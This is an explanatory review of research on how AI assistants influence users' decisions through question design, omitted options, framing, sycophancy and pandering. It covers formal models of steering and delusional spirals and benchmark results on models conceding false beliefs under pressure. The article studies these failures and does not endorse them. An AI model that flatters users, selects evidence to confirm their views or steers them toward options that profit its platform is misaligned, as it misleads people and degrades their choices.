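# How conversational AI assistants shape users' choices: steering, agreement and dependence

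## How a conversation with an assistant can shape a choice

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. People use assistants to write, to look things up and to make decisions, such as whether to move to another city, which treatment to ask a doctor about, or what to say to a brother after a quarrel. Conversations about decisions often run over several turns, each consisting of one message from the user and the assistant's reply. In these turns the assistant asks questions, drops some options, puts others first and reacts to what the user already thinks.

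Any of these moves can steer the user, which here means leading them toward a particular option, topic or next step. The term is neutral, since an assistant can steer people without anyone intending it, and can steer them toward what they would have wanted.

### How many people ask for advice

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT and lists practical guidance among the leading uses. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts guidance at about 29% of interactions, but that category is wide and includes tutoring, which alone makes up roughly a tenth of all messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do in their personal lives, and found about 38,000 among 639,000, or 6%. Three quarters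 of these were about health, careers, relationships or money.

Surveys in the United States offer rougher evidence, based on what users report. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Three months later, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% had used one in the past week. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain more of this gap than three months of growth. Among the users in their poll, 43% had turned to a chatbot for major decisions and 34% said one had played a role in a career change. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed a narrower group, the 27% of online adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, including entertainment. Of these, 41% had used it to explore their finances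 and 11% to explore how to vote.

People consult assistants more readily than they trust them. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup poll on this. About one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, but only 3% of all adults trusted it "a great deal" on money.

### One request, turn by turn

In an invented case, a bookkeeper tells an assistant that she is thinking of leaving her job and asks what she should do. The assistant asks whether the reason is the pay, the work itself or her manager.

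The question is sensible, but it sorts her problem under three headings, and her long commute fits none of them. Designers of older recommendation software saw this kind of narrowing as the service they provided. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (2011) describes a dialogue made up mostly of questions that eliminate items, which spares the user a long list and can help people work out what they want. In an essay for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio is warier of this process. He writes that someone who asks for a restaurant and then answers questions about meat or fish, formality and budget may end up feeling that the assistant made the choice. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) treat each question as dividing the possibilities into groups, from which the user picks the one that looks best on average. An excellent option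 can therefore be eliminated along with the poor ones in its group.

The bookkeeper answers that it is the manager. The assistant then offers three options: look for a job elsewhere, ask for a transfer, or take the matter to the personnel department. It leaves out asking for unpaid leave and waiting four months for her annual bonus. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term choice architecture for how options are selected, ordered and described before someone chooses. Their better-known term, the nudge, means a change in that architecture that predictably shifts choices without removing options or altering incentives. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives the usual example that putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge, while banning or taxing unhealthy food is not. The paper also cites one of the field's large effects, a rise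 in retirement plan participation from 49% to 86% when US employers began to enrol new staff automatically, leaving them free to opt out.

An option that the assistant never mentions fits this definition awkwardly. Unpaid leave still exists, and the bookkeeper can type "what else?", so formally nothing has been removed. But she would only ask if she suspected that something was missing, whereas an employee who wants to opt out of a pension plan already knows there is a form to fill in. The order of the options is a milder influence, because she can see everything on the list. Banchio compares it to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first; some diners go along with him and others ignore him.

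In the third turn she asks the assistant to compare resigning now with staying on. Suppose that seven in ten people in her position find new work within six months. The assistant can tell her this, or it can tell her that three in ten are still looking. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a problem to emphasize and what terms to describe them in. Frey and Ethayarajh cite the classic medical case, in which patients consent far more readily to a treatment when it is described by its survival rate than by its mortality rate.

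Most research on framing has used questionnaires, and the effect might have been weaker in a chat. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this by having 1,648 people work through classic decision problems with a scripted chatbot. One problem was a choice of restaurant, with the distance given in either miles or minutes. Others, including one about job offers, presented an option either neutrally or as already in place. Participants showed both framing effects and status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. Before deciding, some had answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had compared musicians whose fees and ratings depended on those of the musicians before them. The harder conversation strengthened some of the biases. But the researchers had designed it to be taxing, so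 the result is limited evidence of how much an ordinary chat tires people. It does suggest that the bookkeeper's third turn may depend partly on how tiring the first two were.

In the fourth turn she reveals that she would really like to give notice on Friday, and asks if that is crazy. A frank reply would ask how long her savings will last, while a sycophantic one would call the plan brave and overdue. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. One of Anthropic's examples is telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call."

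She has also gone from asking what to do to asking for approval. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) coded this difference in chats about a charity donation, separating people who asked how much to give from people who named a sum and asked what the adviser thought of it. A request for approval gives an agreeable assistant something to agree with. Advice does not always work, however. Participants in the same study preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when the decision carried real incentives.

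At the fifth turn, the assistant ends its reply with an offer. "Shall I draft your resignation letter?" and "Shall we work out a budget for six months without pay?" are both helpful, but each makes one next step almost effortless and leaves the other as much work as before. Such offers have become more common in records of real conversations. If she accepts the letter, she will have it before she has finished deciding whether to resign.

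Suppose she sends it. If talking to a friend who knows the local job market would have served her better, she has over-relied on the assistant. Over-reliance means following an assistant when one's own judgment or another source would have been a better guide. It can happen once, whereas dependence is a lasting pattern in which a person needs the assistant in order to decide, work or cope. The bookkeeper would show dependence if, some months into her next job, she could not answer a difficult email without opening the chat. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers. The same share said AI had improved their decision-making, while 6% said it had made it worse.

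### Dialogue compared with a page of search results

The bookkeeper could have typed her question into a search engine instead. A results page also selects and orders information and carries advertising, so it differs from an assistant partly in degree.

A conversation adapts more closely to the person than search advertising or shop rankings do. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) points out that these have little live contact with the user and must rely on past data, whereas an assistant can draw out preferences during the conversation. It can then match a product to the user's need, or emphasize whichever need leads to the more expensive product. By her fourth message, the bookkeeper has told the assistant about her manager, her mood and her deadline.

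A conversation also follows one line of discussion at a time. A page of search results shows ten links together, and the sixth may carry the headline "Why I regret resigning." In the chat, she answered "the manager" rather than "the pay," so she never saw where a discussion of pay would have led. She can use both tools. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), an analysis of two months of web and assistant use by the same people, found that they tend to use search at the start of an inquiry and assistants later, with some going back and forth. Two thirds of the users in Rainie and Anderson's poll said they check AI answers against other sources. A narrow set of options matters less for people who bring earlier reading into the chat, but an assistant used late in the inquiry is also closer to the decision.

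The last difference is that an assistant can advertise in the same voice it uses to advise. A results page sets advertisements apart in their own box and style, but an assistant can recommend a paid career course in the same friendly tone it just used to discuss a user's savings. Advertisements can also be kept separate from an assistant's replies. According to The Keyword's *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*, OpenAI's test advertisements appear below the replies, with a label. But a label covers only paid content. An article in ProMarket describes shopping assistants that shift attention from best-selling products toward established and often more expensive brands. Shoppers who used AI trusted it less than others trusted ordinary search, yet they spent more, which suggests that distrust offers little protection.

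### Training on human approval

Nobody has to want a flattering assistant in order to get one. Developers first train a model to predict text, which makes it fluent without making it useful in conversation. They then commonly train it on approval. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts as a score $r$, and further training adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

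$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose that two replies are equally accurate and that raters pick the more agreeable one 55 times in 100. The formula then gives agreement a bonus of about 0.2 points. The bonus is small, but it is available in every conversation where the user has an opinion, and training favours whatever raises the score. Users' own ratings can have the same flaw, since people usually rate a reply long before they learn whether the advice was good.

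Anthropic explains its own results similarly. Its automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 18% of those in which the user pushed back. The company thinks that training for helpfulness and empathy, along with hearing only one side of a story, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. Training can also reduce sycophancy. To produce training data, Anthropic had a separate copy of Claude grade pairs of replies to invented relationship problems against the company's written principles, and its next model showed half the sycophancy on that topic. The company does not attribute the whole improvement to the new data, because much else had changed between the two models.

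### Influence that people want

An assistant that had no influence on the bookkeeper would be of no use to her. It has to ask one question first and put one item at the top of any list. She came because she wanted her thinking changed, or at least tested. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* warns that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged might produce assistants that keep people from changing their minds when they want to. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites evidence that people don't accept all advice. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, few people took up moral advice that came with bad reasons.

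For Banchio, whether an assistant's influence is objectionable depends on whose interests it serves. The same questions that lead a diner to the best restaurant can lead to the one that paid most, if the platform earns its money that way. Other writers look at whether the influence bypasses a person's judgment, and the exact tests for undue influence remain in dispute.

Different kinds of evidence would reveal different parts of the bookkeeper's story. Researchers can use a formal model to calculate how far an assistant with a known aim could push her, provided that she chooses as the equations assume. In tests without human users, they can submit her story a thousand times with small changes and see when the assistant starts to encourage her, but they cannot tell whether she would listen. Testing that requires a randomised experiment, preferably with a no-chat control, a group that makes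 the same decision without talking to an assistant, but few experimenters can put a real job at stake. Records of real conversations include decisions about real jobs, but Anthropic concedes that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Dependence takes time to develop, so only studies that follow people for weeks or longer have much chance of detecting it. Surveys reach the most people but can only record what those people have noticed. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated by a chatbot, which leaves out anyone an assistant steered without their knowing.

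## What formal models predict about options and beliefs

A formal model represents the user and the assistant by a few explicit rules, so anyone can work out what follows from them. Economists and cognitive scientists have modelled two kinds of influence, one over which option a user ends up with and the other over what she comes to believe.

### Steering by dividing up the options

Banchio and colleagues model a user looking for one item among several, such as a restaurant. Each item has a value to her and a value to the platform that runs the assistant. The platform's value might be a commission, or it might reflect a public aim, such as showing people a wider range of sources. The platform knows its own values but not hers, and at first she does not know hers either.

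Each question divides the items into groups. The user learns each group's average value at no cost and picks the group with the highest. If groups tie, she picks the one the platform prefers. The next question divides the group she picked, and so on until one item is left.

Suppose she would value restaurant A at 10, B at 6, C at 3 and D at 1. If the assistant asks "B, or something else?", she compares 6 with the average of A, C and D, which is about 4.67, and takes B. If it asks "A, or something else?", she compares 10 with 3.33 and takes A. Both are ordinary questions and neither contains a false statement, but the first leaves her 4 points worse off. A platform that earns more from B can get her to choose it just by asking the first question.

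No series of questions could have led her to C or D. The four restaurants average 5, and Banchio and colleagues prove that a conversation can only end at an item worth at least the overall average. When a question splits a set into groups, the group averages, weighted by size, average to that of the whole set, so at least one group's average must be as high as the whole set's. The user always picks the group with the highest average, so the average of the remaining items never falls. The last item left is therefore worth at least 5.

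The converse also holds, and the assistant needs only one question. An item at or above the overall average is worth at least as much as the average of the others, so she accepts it if the assistant offers it alone against "something else."

The result limits the harm, since the average is also what she could expect from choosing at random. But she can still end up with something much worse than the best option. Suppose that of ten restaurants, one is worth 10 to her, one is worth 3 and eight are worth 1. When asked whether she wants the one worth 3 "or something else," she compares 3 with the others' average of 2 and accepts, although the others include the restaurant worth 10. Long lists help a platform to steer, because the poor items lower the average of whatever group contains the best one.

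Banchio and colleagues also show that the user never regrets an answer, in a narrow sense of regret. She would regret choosing a group if the next question offered her nothing better than the average of some group she had turned down, and at least one option that was worse. The averaging argument rules this out, but the definition ignores the best items in the groups she rejected. The user who took B turned down a group averaging 4.67, so she has no regret in this sense, even though she missed A. A platform that asked its users whether they would change any of their answers could therefore get a reassuring result even if it had left them with much worse options than they could have had.

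### Why the platform should randomise

The platform, for its part, does not know the user's tastes. Suppose items W, X, Y and Z earn the platform 10, 9, 8 and 1. The user values Z at 3, one other item at 1 and the remaining two at 0. Her average value across the four items is 1, so the platform can only just get her to choose the item she values at 1.

Suppose the platform always offers W first. If W is the item she likes a little, she takes it, because the other three also average 1 and ties are broken in the platform's favor. If that item is X, she declines W. The three remaining items then average 1.33, so the platform can no longer get her to take X, and she ends up with Z. The platform earns 1 when it could have earned 9. Every fixed order fails like this against some user. The largest share of the achievable profit that a fixed order can guarantee is the least profitable item's value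 divided by the second most profitable item's. That share is one ninth here, and with other numbers it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Choosing the first recommendation at random does better. In this example, the best lottery recommends W, X and Y with nearly equal chances and guarantees the platform, on average, about 41% of what it would earn if it knew her tastes perfectly. For any list of $n$ items, the best lottery guarantees at least $1/(n-1)$ of that payoff, and no policy can guarantee a larger share for every list of that length. This share is a third for four items and about 2% for fifty. These figures are for the worst possible user, so a platform would usually earn more. They measure only the platform's success, and a high figure can accompany a good or a bad result for the user.

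More elaborate questions do not improve the guarantee. The platform only needs to ask "This one, or something else?", so an assistant that steers as well as the model allows would look like one that just makes suggestions. The paper, which came from work done in large part at Google Research, is presented as a theoretical exercise and does not claim that platforms should use the policy.

### What protects the user

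The result depends largely on two assumptions about the user. The first is that she is short-sighted and takes the best group on offer without considering what later questions might turn up. A more patient user would have refused B, leaving A, C and D, with an average of 4.67. Of these, only A is worth that much, so she would have ended up at the best restaurant whatever the platform asked next. She cannot know this because she sees only averages, but she can know that continuing will bring her at least 4.67 and perhaps more. Whether she gives up a certain 6 for that depends on her taste for risk and her patience with questions. People who have learned that "something else" often contains a better item should be harder to steer.

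The second assumption, that she sees the average value of a group without effort, is harder to defend. In a real chat she would judge "something else" by the assistant's description, by what she already knows or by the best example that comes to mind. The question about B fails if she immediately thinks of A, but works better than the model predicts if she has no idea what else there is. Banchio and colleagues call the average a natural signal and suggest another reading, in which the questions concern tastes, such as whether she prefers red or blue shoes. On either reading she can only answer the questions, so she cannot type the name of a restaurant that a friend mentioned.

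Two extensions each relax a further assumption. In the first, the user has an alternative elsewhere, whose value the platform does not know, and she leaves if every group looks worse than that alternative. The platform's best policy then includes lists of three or more options and gives every item some chance of appearing on its own. In the second, the platform may hide items. If the user knows nothing about the hidden items and will stay regardless, the platform's best policy is to show her only the most profitable item. The floor then no longer holds, because the theorem covers only the items she sees. The bookkeeper whose assistant never mentioned unpaid leave is in this position. Hiding items stops being profitable once the user can tell what the missing items are worth and can get them somewhere else.

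### Evidence chosen to agree

In that model the user's tastes stay fixed and she merely discovers them in a convenient order. Models of sycophancy deal with changes in belief. They rest on Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise the odds of a belief $H$ after a piece of evidence $e$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\text{not } H \mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \text{not } H)}$$

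The last fraction is how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the bookkeeper suspects, at odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%), that her manager wants her gone. When she mentions this, the assistant replies with supporting evidence, such as that managers often cancel meetings with people they are avoiding. If each such item is twice as likely when the suspicion is right, the first raises the odds to 3 to 1. Three more raise them to 6, 12 and then 24 to 1, so after four turns she is 96% sure. She has updated correctly if the items are a fair sample of the evidence. Two supporting items and two equally strong opposing ones would have left her at 60%.

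Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of this kind. The topic is a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her beliefs, so that someone 70% sure of an answer voices it seven times in ten.
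2. The bot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which points to the true answer with a probability of three in five.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial bot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate sets the share of rounds in which the bot backs up whatever the user said last. The bot is not designed to favor either answer, but its support can strengthen her current belief, which then shapes what she says next, so small shifts in belief can grow.

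Each report multiplies the odds in favor of the answer it supports by 1.5. A user who starts undecided needs twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the false answer, which the paper calls a catastrophic delusional spiral. The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates.

Almost no users spiralled with an impartial bot. Spirals were already significantly more common when the bot was sycophantic one time in ten, and half of users spiralled when it was always sycophantic, because its replies then had no connection with the truth. A comparison bot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, also caused spirals, but fewer at every rate, so agreement did harm beyond that of falsehood alone.

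Limiting the bot to true statements reduced the number of spirals, but not to the level seen with an impartial bot. When the user voices the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, and a bot that always flatters will report that piece. When she voices the true answer, she hears misleading evidence only if both pieces are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user therefore gets misleading evidence in 40% of rounds, the same as with an impartial bot. But the figure rises with her confidence in the false answer, and it passes 50% when she is about 71% sure. Beyond that point, the bot's true statements make her more confident in the false answer on average. Three misleading reports in a row are enough to push an undecided user past 71%.

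### Warning the user

So far the simulated user has assumed that the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues next modelled a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic, but not how often, and who estimates the rate as they talk. On average this works well. If the bot flatters her often, she notices and stops giving weight to its replies, so her belief stays near 50%. If it flatters her less, she still learns the truth from it.

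Among warned users, spirals became rare but did not disappear. PPC Land's *always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users mit model finds* reports that the vertical axis ends at 1.5% on the chart for warned users, compared with 60% for unwarned ones. Spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot at sycophancy rates between 0.1 and 0.5, and declined from about 0.6, where the flattery is easier to detect. When warned users talked to a bot limited to true statements, the excess persisted at every rate from 0.2 upwards. This truthful bot misled them more often than the one that invented evidence, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence. The paper compares this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

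Chandra and colleagues treat the simulated user as a best case, arguing that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it is unsurprising that people are too. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the user calculates perfectly but hears from no one else for 100 rounds and gives every report its full weight. Someone who barely reacts to each report, or who talks to another person partway through, might do better. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* raises a similar objection, that a two-answer question and an idealised user differ greatly from real conversations. Real conversations do escalate, as the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) show, but the simulation cannot be used to estimate how often.

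A later model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), adds the user's biases, her liking for flattery and the quality of her sources. Her opinion can then settle in either of two states, one of them delusional, and can switch between them, so she can recover from a delusion.

### Examples drawn from the user's hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a less aggressive kind of sycophancy. The assistant starts from the user's hypothesis and produces examples that would be typical if it were true, rather than searching for the evidence that would please her most. For example, a user who suspects that start-ups fail because founders quarrel asks for cases of failure. The assistant gives her cases of quarrelling founders, and she treats them as a sample of start-up failures in general.

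The average belief across many such users provably does not change. Suppose 150 people are each 60% sure of explanation X and 40% sure of explanation Y. If they name an explanation in proportion to those beliefs, 90 will name X and 60 will name Y. Suppose also that one kind of example turns up two times in three under X and one time in three under Y, and that a second kind has these figures reversed. The assistant draws examples from X for the first 90 people and from Y for the other 60. Of the 150, 80 receive an example that favours X, and their confidence in X rises to 75%. The other 70 receive one that favours Y, and their confidence in X falls to 43%. The average is still 60%, because the examples arrive in the proportions that the users' beliefs already implied.

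However, individuals' beliefs do change. A person who keeps naming X keeps getting examples drawn from X, and becomes nearly certain of it. After a long conversation, about 90 of the 150 would be sure of X and 60 sure of Y, and the share who are right would be the same as the share who guessed right at the start. An experiment that recorded only average belief would find no effect. With an unbiased source, all 150 would move toward whichever explanation was true.

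Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw three numbers, 2-4-6, that followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then received another set of three numbers from an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a narrower guess, such as "increases by 2," also fits 2-4-6. The researchers varied how the assistant chose its sets.

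| Sets the assistant supplied | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice, without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the assistant had instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but no instructions about the numbers. In that group, 11.8% of people found the rule.

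Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as an assistant told to confirm users' guesses. It did not have to say anything false, since sets like 8-10-12 fit both the true rule and the narrower one. Random sets probably did better than contradicting ones because they violated more assumptions at once. For example, the contradicting set 2-8-14 disproves "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps.

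The findings on confidence are more solid than those on discovery. Among people who never found the rule, those whose sets fitted their guess gained 10.5 points of confidence, while those whose sets contradicted it lost 15.8. But the difference in discovery rates between the fitting and contradicting groups, 8.4% against 14.1%, could be due to chance. The fivefold gap in discovery between random sets and GPT-5.1's own choice is much larger, though it comes from an exploratory comparison. Uneven dropout may also explain part of that gap, since 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, against 2% of the group with fitting sets. The task took about five minutes and had low stakes. The assistant also chose every set, whereas someone with a hunch about her own manager can look for evidence herself.

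### Users who expect to be flattered

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a model that suggests the opposite. In the model, the assistant has real information about the best choice but slants its advice toward whatever the user is leaning to. Users know roughly how large the slant usually is and subtract it.

Suppose two people are deciding how much of a $1,000 bonus to invest. One leans toward $700 and the other toward $300. The assistant's information points to $500, but it shifts its advice $100 toward each person's leaning, so it suggests $600 to the first and $400 to the second. If both expect this slant, they correct for it and read the advice as $500. If they then give the advice the same weight as their own opinion, they settle on $600 and $400. The gap between their choices shrinks from $400 to $200, even though the assistant flattered them both.

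In general the gap between the two changes by

$$w\,[\,2(\beta - \hat{\beta}) - \Delta\,]$$

where $w$ is the weight users give to the advice, $\beta$ is the actual slant, $\hat{\beta}$ is the slant they expect and $\Delta$ is the gap at the start. If they judge the slant correctly, the first term vanishes and the gap shrinks, however large the slant is. If they take the advice at face value, the gap in the example still shrinks, from $400 to $300. It grows only when the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half the original gap, here $200. In this example the assistant would have to suggest more than $700 to the person who leaned toward $700, and less than $300 to the other.

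The model thus predicts that more flattery than users expect will weaken convergence, that ordinary flattery will not prevent it on average, and that naive users will converge less than experienced ones. In an experiment by the same researchers, an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, and people who used AI less than weekly converged less. Both results fit the model. But the experiment did not randomly assign how often people used AI, so frequent and infrequent users may differ in other ways.

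### Which assumption decides

The predictions differ mainly because the users make different assumptions about how the assistant chose what to tell them. The unwarned user in Chandra and colleagues' model and the user in Batista and Griffiths' model both mistake a biased selection for a fair sample, so they become overconfident. The users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model know about the bias and correct for it. If Batista and Griffiths' user knew that the examples came from her own hypothesis, she would see that they were no evidence for it, and her confidence in it would stay at 60%.

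But she would learn nothing about the truth either. Correcting for flattery removes false confidence, but it moves her closer to the right answer only if the reply also contains some information. Conlon and Schwardmann assume that it does. In their model, the assistant adds a slant of fairly predictable size to its honest estimate, so a user can subtract the slant. This correction would not restore evidence that the assistant left out.

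The warned users in the simulations fall in between. Most of them successfully discount the flattery, much as Conlon and Schwardmann would expect, and the remaining spirals occur in the few conversations where chance misleads users about both the bot and the question. The two results are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann's concerns averages, while that of Chandra and colleagues concerns rare disasters. An assistant could improve most people's decisions and still leave a small fraction badly deluded, which would be many people at current levels of use.

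Real users may well not correct for flattery in the way the optimistic model requires. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it. It is also unclear how much flattery a well-informed user should expect. Chandra and colleagues take a rough sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% from tests that another group published in 2025. Batista and Griffiths report that in only 14.7% of cases in the same tests, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. The rate depends heavily on what one counts as sycophancy, and the models have changed since the tests.

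The user's habits may also affect how sycophantic the assistant is. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, derive sycophancy from a company's wish to look reliable, whereas the other belief models take it as given. In their model, the user knows how well the assistant performs in the areas the company advertises, but not in the one she is asking about.

Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $100,000 and the evidence points to $110,000. A precise model gives the evidence more weight and answers $108,000, while a less precise one should stay closer to her expectation, at perhaps $105,000. An answer further from the user's expectation is therefore a sign of a better model. Honest reporting is never the company's best policy, whether users check every answer equally often or check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. In the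 first case, the company does best to have the weaker model give answers further from the user's expectation than its estimate warrants. In the second, the company benefits from moving some answers closer to that expectation than the model's estimate warrants, because those answers attract less scrutiny.

Cheng and Reshidi's model produces sycophancy without any reward for agreement, which suggests a possible cause besides the training on human approval described earlier. It also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic and vanish where the AI is either almost useless or nearly as good as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi assume that users follow a fixed habit of checking and know the company's policy, which few real users do. Checking expected answers as often as surprising ones would remove this motive for flattery, but in the model the user would then get exaggerated answers instead.

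## Tests of the models themselves: agreement, framing and questions

In the formal models, the assistant's behaviour is an assumption, for example that it flatters in half of all rounds. Researchers can check how real assistants behave without recruiting participants, by having a script or a second language model play the user. They keep the request the same, change one thing about the user and compare the replies over many runs.

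A long conversation is harder to control because two versions of it diverge after the first reply. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated user with an assigned personality and a neutral one usually continue from the same saved opening question and reply, so their conversations at least start the same way. Other tests vary how often the user objects, and another language model scores each reply. Such tests need no human participants, which helps explain how Conlon and Schwardmann could compare 102 models and Myra Cheng and colleagues could compare 11.

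These tests cannot show what people do after reading the replies, and simulated users talk differently from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users ask more questions and are more polite. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated the realism of candidate simulators without knowing which model was which. Such ratings help identify simulators that sound like people, but those simulators can still react to advice differently than people would.

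### Adopting the user's politics

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five American political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. The characters argued with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, and never named their ideology. The DeepSeek model ended each chat with one codeword if it judged that the character had convinced the assistant, and another if the character had given up.

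*AI Pandering* reports that the assistants converged toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This figure is hard to interpret because the simulated user judged its own success and some of its assigned beliefs are easy to accept. For example, the mainstream conservative believed that elections should be secure and transparent, while the mainstream liberal believed that American elections already are. An assistant could agree with both without pandering to either.

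The researchers ended each chat with questions whose wording never changed, so the answers give firmer evidence. One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" in roughly 60–70% of its chats with the most conservative character, compared with over 85% for the centrist and liberal ones. Its softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT adapted mainly where it could hedge without saying anything false, and its answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good and on the main cause of global warming barely changed from one character to another.

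Bisbee and colleagues measured how close each reply was in meaning to the user's message, on a scale where 1 is identical, to see how quickly the assistants adapted. Average similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the character and tone, and rose by only 0.0016 per turn. Most of the increase came from chats with the most conservative character, whose messages started furthest from the assistant's replies. The small increase fits the researchers' view that pandering appears early. However, similarity is weak evidence of agreement, because a rebuttal also resembles the message it answers.

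The adaptation extended to requests unrelated to politics. When the characters asked for restaurants, ChatGPT gave 39% of its health-food recommendations to the most left-wing of the five, compared with the 20% expected under equal treatment. Such restaurants were only a small part of its suggestions, though, and its recommendations of bars and Italian food hardly varied. The pattern was stronger for books. Grok made 98% of its recommendations of Naomi Klein to the progressive character, and ChatGPT made 66% of its recommendations of George Orwell to the populist one. This could be good service, since a progressive reader may well enjoy Naomi Klein. But the characters had not asked for authors of any political leaning, and a reader cannot see what the others were recommended.

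Bisbee and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in WildChat, a public collection that includes about 838,000 English conversations with older ChatGPT models. They compiled 60 pairs of politically coded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker," and scored the user's and the assistant's wording from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They excluded chats in which the user asked for a particular slant. A user score one point higher was associated with an assistant score 0.32 points higher, and the result was almost the same when they compared only chats on the same topic.

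People also repeat each other's words out of courtesy or for clarity, so the WildChat result is better evidence that assistants adopt users' vocabulary than that they adopt their opinions. The sample was lopsided, with only three users who explicitly called themselves conservative. The researchers regard their staged conversations as an upper bound on pandering, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users do.

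### Giving way under pressure

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested whether a model would defend a correct answer against a user who never concedes. The simulated user makes a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. One hundred of the opening questions rest on a false belief, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and another hundred rest on a stereotype. The model "collapses" when it asserts the false belief or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice, and vaguer concessions do not count.

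| Model | False belief: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which may have affected its score.

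All of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses on stereotypes came after the fifth turn, so a five-turn test would have missed them. Tests with prewritten objections also miss failures. By the fifth turn, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 20% of the false beliefs when the objections were prewritten, and on 50% when the simulated user could respond to what it had said. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because safety training penalises endorsing them, while no comparable training teaches models to stand by a fact.

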